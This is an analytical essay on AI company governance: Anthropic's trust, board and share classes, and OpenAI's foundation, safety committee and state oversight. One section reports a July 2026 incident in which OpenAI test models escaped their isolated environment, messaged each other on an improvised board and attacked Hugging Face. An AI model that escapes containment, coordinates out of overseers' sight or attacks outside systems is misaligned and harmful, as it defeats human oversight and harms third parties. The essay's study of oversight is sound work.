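Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain major actions. Its 2024 charter required five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares with at least half the votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, by 2026 Anthropic also had to give notice before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice is much weaker than a veto, because trustees who object must either persuade their directors to stop the action or replace those directors in time.

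*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. A *Wall Street Journal* report, published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), said the trust can block some important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Management therefore still seems to decide whether to train a model, release it or give an army access, unless the board steps in.

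### Trustees and directors so far

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only original trustee who remains. Fellow trustee Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

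In early October, shortly before Anthropic listed on the stock market, loops described the board as follows:

| Who elects the directors | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; one empty seat |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president |
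| Preferred shareholders with votes | Yasmin Razavi |

The trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees held a majority until April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board. Kreps resigned five weeks later, and the trust had not replaced him by early October.

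The trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of them was empty, so it had only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken a tie between the trust's directors and the other three. The empty seat therefore favored management, and the trustees could have prevented this by filling it.

### What the listing changed

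Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The trust kept its right to elect most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, says the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members. That term refers to seats, whether or not they are filled, so a vacancy could still leave the trust without a majority in practice.

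The listing greatly increased the seven co-founders' formal power. A company they own together holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors have the other 49.9%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

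Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%, and that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. This gives a senior manager a formal role in nominations under an arrangement meant to make directors more independent of shareholders, although the trust still elects its own directors.

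### How shareholders could overrule the trustees

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might need correcting. It said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not give the percentages.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Shareholders could amend the trust's powers by either of two routes:

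| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All votes counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Founders' voting common shares | A majority | 75% |
| First investors' preferred shares (Series A) | A majority | 50% |
| Other preferred shares with votes | A majority | 75% |

The first row alone is one route, and the second route required shareholders to meet the conditions in all three of the other rows. The trust's own shares and non-voting shares did not count.

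Either route also required the consent of 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six votes, so even if all three other directors wanted to weaken the trust, they would need the votes of three of the trust's four directors. This strong protection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that shareholders could act without the trustees. Stein-Perlman suggested that the statement might refer to the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. In the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no shareholder override, and likewise concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement.

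The listing seems to have changed the override again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Reuters reported that Anthropic has also planned for the trust's special share to disappear, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. The 75% and 85% thresholds therefore come from Anthropic's 2024 design of the override and may no longer apply.

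If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people who build the models. Employees could refuse to help the founders overrule the trust, and many may care about safety. But the founders run the company, and employees who own ordinary shares would also lose money if the trust held back a valuable model.

### Is the trust too weak or too strong?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argued that shareholders might never need to use the override, because the threat alone could keep trustees from opposing them. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret because its terms would look bad. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told a journalist around the same time that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not elect directors or help override the trust.

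Stein-Perlman later softened his view and tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable. He had also worried about a clause that lets the company and some large shareholders enforce the trust agreement, but someone told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules.

His complaint about secrecy has held up better. As late as October 2026, loops pointed out that another unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might oblige the trust to elect particular directors. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had chosen him, and loops had to work it out by elimination. Publishing the documents that govern the trust would settle most of these questions, with little obvious downside for Anthropic.

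Anthropic says its trustees are independent because they hold no equity and are separate from management and investors. That removes one important conflict of interest, but trustees can still take jobs at the company. Cuéllar moved directly from the trust to a senior post at Anthropic, whereas the Sanders bill would make commissioners wait five years before working for a company they oversaw. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favored Anthropic while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a similar offer has a reason to avoid fighting with management.

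Critics also question the trustees' expertise. Two of the original five, alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had worked on AI risk, but both had left by April 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the present trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members are not indifferent to the danger, since Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the risk of human extinction from AI. But they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a test result is alarming.

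The Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter criticize giving "mission guardians" the power to override investors. According to Fortune (2026), only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have done so within a for-profit business. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of its social mission, and the two sides later fought in court. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days. These cases show that such arrangements can be unstable. But a guardian must sometimes clash with investors to be useful, and three companies are too few to show that the arrangements usually fail.

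Anthropic's record share sale suggests that investors were not very worried about the trust. They may think its goals fit well with making money, or they may expect it never to use its power. The second explanation would support Stein-Perlman's original concern.

### A government with 30% of the votes

Suppose a government holds 30% of the votes in an AI developer that has a similar trust but no special founders' share. Overruling the trust takes 75% of all votes at first and 85% later.

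| | 75% threshold | 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to block an override | More than 25% | More than 15% |
| Can the government block alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Extra votes it needs to override the trust | 45% | 55% |
| Share of all other shareholders' votes this represents | 64% | 79% |

The government can protect the trust by itself under both thresholds, but it needs other shareholders' votes to overrule the trust. After the threshold rises, it could sell almost half its shares and still have a veto.

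Say the founders hold 20% of the votes, three investment funds hold 10% each, and small shareholders hold the remaining 20%. The government and the funds together have 60%, so under the 75% threshold they can overrule the trust against the founders' wishes if they persuade holders of three quarters of the small shareholders' votes. Low turnout makes this harder because the threshold counts all votes, including those that nobody casts. If holders of only 70% of the small shareholders' votes take part, the override fails even if they all support it, because the total reaches only 74%.

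The government, founders and funds together have 80% of the votes, so they don't need the small shareholders under the lower threshold. Under the 85% threshold, they also need a quarter of the small shareholders' votes. The higher threshold newly allows the founders to block an override alone, as the government already could.

These results depend on the type of shares the government owns. If 40% of the company's shares are non-voting and the government's 30% are all voting shares, the government has half the votes. It needs only half of the other votes to reach 75%. If it accepts non-voting shares, it cannot vote on the override.

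A route like the one in Anthropic's 2024 charter that counts groups of shareholders separately could bypass the government's veto. If the government owned only common shares, it would belong to none of those groups, and the founders and preferred shareholders could meet the shareholder thresholds without it. Anthropic's new structure would also give a government much less power than its stake suggests. The public voting shares carry 49.9% of general votes, so someone with 30% of those shares has only 14.97% of the votes. If the old 85% rule applied to general votes, that would be just too few to block a decision.

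A veto over the override would also give the government influence over the trustees. If investors wanted to abolish the trust because its directors had delayed a model, the trustees might keep their powers only because the government voted against the override. A minister could remind them of this before asking them to help with a surveillance program, and the pressure would not appear in any voting record.

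The developer could prevent this by adapting the rule for deadlocks among Anthropic's founders. On any proposal to change the trust, the government's votes would be divided in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. If all shareholders voted, an override would need support from 75% of the other votes, and the government could not protect or remove the trustees. The public would lose its veto over the trust's abolition, which seems a reasonable tradeoff if the government is the most likely source of pressure on the trustees.

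### Who should choose the trustees?

Trustees who choose their own successors don't need to please a president, party or investor to keep their posts. But no outsider can vote them out, and a bad majority can keep itself in control. If each of five trustees independently has a 30% chance of capture, the chance that at least three are captured is 16.3%. If all five terms end each year and a simple majority fills every seat, those three can replace the other two within a year. Five-year terms that end one at a time would be safer, because honest trustees would stay long enough to object and warn others.

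| Who names the trustees | Gain in independence | Loss in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| The existing trustees | No politician or investor can offer them another term | The public cannot remove them, and their mistakes can outlast them |
| Political parties | Opposition parties can name people who will resist the government | Parties can divide the seats and blame one another for the results |
| Courts | Judges with secure posts do not need the company's or the government's favor | Voters usually cannot remove the judges or the people they choose |
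| Professional bodies | Experts can question managers' technical claims | The body answers to its members, some of whom may work for the developer |

Parties are the most accountable to voters, but RAI shows how easily they can divide a shared institution into parts that each controls. Courts are better suited to removing a trustee for misconduct than to picking one who understands AI. The reverse is true of professional bodies, though a large developer could win over their members with grants and jobs.

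A state that wants trustees at its AI developer could combine these methods so that no single method fills three of the five seats. For example, existing trustees could choose two, professional bodies two and a court one. Anyone trying to capture a majority would then have to influence at least two selection processes. A court could also dismiss trustees for stated failings, and the charter could bar them from working for the developer for five years after they leave. In the United States, the trustees' power should come from the company's charter so that a president cannot dismiss them.

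## OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, although nobody had the legal power to overrule it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The committee has formally asked for delays twice. It is unclear whether anyone told it about the failures that led to OpenAI's most serious security incident, in July 2026. Since October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California have also been able to enforce commitments from OpenAI in court.

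### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest. Investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary but had no vote on who ran it.

The board needed the cooperation of people who had no vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. Employees also stood to lose money because a planned sale of their shares, at a valuation of about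 $86 billion, was in doubt. Reuters reported that some investors considered suing the board, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which was written by a group of lawyers and a former employee who campaigned against OpenAI's later plans.

The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

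None of this proves that the dismissal was right. The directors gave almost no evidence for their accusation, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a decision nobody had explained to them. But Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, influenced the result more than any director did.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make the company independent of the nonprofit, which would have become a minority shareholder and made charitable grants. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that a future board could therefore, in theory, dismiss Altman again.

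The final version took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's business now belongs to a public benefit corporation, the same type of company as Anthropic. At the time, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

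The foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, as long as the foundation holds this stock, only it can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and keep this control.

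Other shareholders can challenge the foundation only by voting to remove directors. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining votes. The foundation chooses the replacement for any director they remove.

### One group of people on two boards

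These powers matter less if the foundation and the company have the same directors. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI said shared directors would avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and the business advance together.

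A body that is supposed to check another needs to be able to disagree with it, although disagreement between two boards risks paralyzing a company. Directors who sit on both boards must put the charitable mission first at the foundation, while at the company they must also consider investors, except on safety and security. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

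The foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, joined both boards. On 9 September, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to its board alone. The appointment met a deadline in the California agreement about six weeks early, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. Christiano's expertise in AI safety makes his appointment more than a formality, but if the foundation's board decides by simple majority, he and Kolter would need four more votes to replace the company's directors, all from people who sit on the company's board.

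OpenAI defends the overall structure by arguing that its mission requires a great deal of money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) said that the nonprofit remained in control and now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. OpenAI had earlier told California's attorney general, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that its opponents had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

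Critics reply that the nonprofit gave up far more than it received. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars, because the old structure had capped investors' profits and reserved the rest for the nonprofit. The old structure had also let the nonprofit manage the whole business, while its direct authority now covers only safety and security, plus the short list of decisions that need its approval. Not For Private Gain objects, for example, that directors may still weigh profits against the mission when they decide how to lobby.

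### The committee that can stop a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In making these decisions, the committee may consider only the mission.

The agreement describes both an "effective approval right" and a power to halt releases. Inaction by the committee would block a release only if each release needed its approval. The contract that would settle whether approval is required is not public, and neither is the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority.

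In November 2025 the committee's members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with Not For Private Gain, worried in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that part-time directors might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. The foundation's right to extra shares adds to the pressure not to block products, since it rewards fast growth.

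Kolter's testimony in a May 2026 trial is the best evidence that the committee uses its power. He said that it had twice formally requested a delay to models, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This weakens an objection from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, why or for how long. Because managers readily accepted the requests, the testimony also provides little evidence of what would happen if they resisted.

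The incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models it had not released. Some of them escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain put together this timeline:

- From 12 May, AI agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board.
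- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI needed a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and disclosed this on 21 July.

The committee oversees the development and release of models, so it could probably have stopped the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

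Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help with this oversight. Under the California agreement, the company must provide any staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The board could therefore require the company to provide engineers for the committee, but nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of the company.

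### Keyholders elected by two states

Members of the public generally cannot sue to make a charity follow its purpose. State attorneys general do it for them, which gives two elected officials power over OpenAI that they would not have over an ordinary company.

| | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general who made the deal | Kathy Jennings | Rob Bonta |
| Source of authority | The foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, and the attorney general represents its beneficiaries | The foundation holds charitable assets in California |
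| Changes that require 21 days' notice | A change of control, of the company's mission or of the foundation's Class N rights | The same changes, or moving either headquarters out of the state |
| Where disputes go | Delaware's courts, under its charity law | San Francisco's Superior Court, under the agreement |

The beneficiaries in Delaware's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only Delaware's voters can replace the attorney general, who represents those beneficiaries.

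Neither attorney general has a formal veto. If the foundation wanted to give up its right to choose directors, it would have to give notice, and an attorney general who objected would have about three weeks to persuade it or ask a judge to intervene. In California, that period doesn't begin until the notice contains all the material facts, and the foundation must pay for the experts who review it. OpenAI also can't end the California agreement without the state's written consent.

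The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's specific promises, such as keeping the safety committee inside the foundation and publishing a yearly report on the mission. They can also sue if the foundation's directors breach their duties, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a suit would be much harder to win than one over a specific promise, because a judge would have to find that the committee had failed to put safety first, and a bad technical judgment would not be enough. The attorneys general cannot run the company or choose its directors. Their authority over the company depends on the foundation's, so anything that weakens the foundation's authority also weakens theirs.

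Having two enforcers helps because either can go to court without the other. But Jennings and Bonta are both Democrats who negotiated with OpenAI together, so they are not fully independent of each other. Either may also hesitate to sue OpenAI for fear that it will leave the state. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. California's agreement mentions OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its economic impact of more than a billion dollars a year. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists the company's promise to stay in California among the concessions Bonta won.

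### Lawsuits, investigations and a delayed listing

The restructuring has so far survived its main court challenge, a $150 billion lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, over the company's shift away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Officials have become more active since then. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI in June over user safety, data practices and child protection. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, none of these inquiries had publicly led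 to a court order against OpenAI under the restructuring agreements.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It has also cut the valuation it is seeking in private fundraising, from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because of weak interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

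A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control, since the Class N stock could stay in place. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's control and the committee's contractual rights would both survive a listing. Public shareholders could still make it harder for the committee to hold back a major model. If it did, the share price might fall within minutes, and thousands of employees would see their savings shrink. Employees' financial interests helped defeat the board in 2023.

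### If Washington became a shareholder

The 5% stake reportedly offered to the federal government would give it very little formal power over OpenAI. Ordinary shares do not elect directors, and the foundation would have to approve any new shares that did. The government could only help remove a director. The effect would depend on where its shares came from, which OpenAI has not said. The table uses the October 2025 holdings and assumes that every share votes.

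| Source of the 5% | Foundation's stake afterwards | Private investors' votes needed to remove a director, with the government's support |
|---|---|---|
| No federal stake | 26% | 90% |
| New shares | 24.7% | 88% |
| The foundation's own shares | 21% | 83% |

Taking the shares from the foundation would avoid diluting OpenAI's other investors, at the charity's expense. It would also give the attorneys general their strongest grounds to object, because charities generally may not give away assets for someone else's benefit.

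Federal ownership on this scale would probably not free OpenAI from state law. In 1824, in a case about a Georgia bank, the Supreme Court held that a government that buys shares in a trading company does not pass its sovereign privileges on to the company. The Court had stopped Maryland from taxing the Second Bank of the United States in 1819, but Congress had created that bank to carry out federal functions. Delaware and California could therefore still enforce their agreements against OpenAI if the federal government were a minority owner. Congress could override those agreements by statute, and might well do so if the government took a much larger stake.

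The attorneys general would reach practical limits sooner, because a state attorney general has no right to read a classified contract. A federal agency could therefore use a model in ways that neither state learned about. The committee's role is also unclear, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

The federal government may not need votes. It can offer OpenAI large contracts or cancel them, delay a release, and refuse the export licenses that some foreign data centers need for advanced chips. I think these powers would make a 5% vote almost irrelevant. Microsoft's role in the events of 2023 is a good precedent, since it prevailed by controlling computing power and jobs. Contracts also let a government request particular work, rather than only block actions. Control of the board would still give the government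 more influence, because a chief executive can refuse a contract or challenge an export decision in court, but would find it much harder to refuse directors who can dismiss him.

A charter could require managers to notify the safety committee in writing, within a day, of any federal request about a model's release or instructions. Some committee members would need security clearances to read these reports. The charter could not stop a president from making threats, but the committee could at least make an informed decision to refuse, and a court could later examine the record.

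### What it takes to refuse

Suppose a safety committee has an 80% chance of hearing about a dangerous model in time, an 80% chance of recognizing the danger if it does, and an 80% chance of then enforcing its refusal. It would stop only 51% of dangerous models. If managers told the committee about the warning signs only 30% of the time, it would stop only 19%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a stronger formal veto may achieve little if nobody tells the committee what the tests found.

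The committee should therefore be able to get information without management's permission. It could have direct access to test results and incident logs, and employees could have a protected way to contact it. Four part-time directors could not read all of this, so they would need full-time engineers whom the company could not fire or reward with shares.

If the committee refuses to approve a release, enforcement has to work that day, because a lawsuit might take months and customers would already be using the model by then. The company's servers could block a release until the committee approved it electronically. Managers could still rebuild the system without that lock, but that would take time and many people's help, so an attorney general would have a better chance of hearing about it and getting an emergency court order.

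The committee also has to prepare for the reaction if it plans to hold back a valuable model. In 2023 the directors had no convincing explanation ready, no successor whom the staff would accept, and no other supplier of computing power. The committee should write down its reasons beforehand, share as much as it safely can with employees, and know who will run the company if the chief executive resigns. The foundation could help by setting aside money to keep essential staff through a dispute, which it could afford because its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026.
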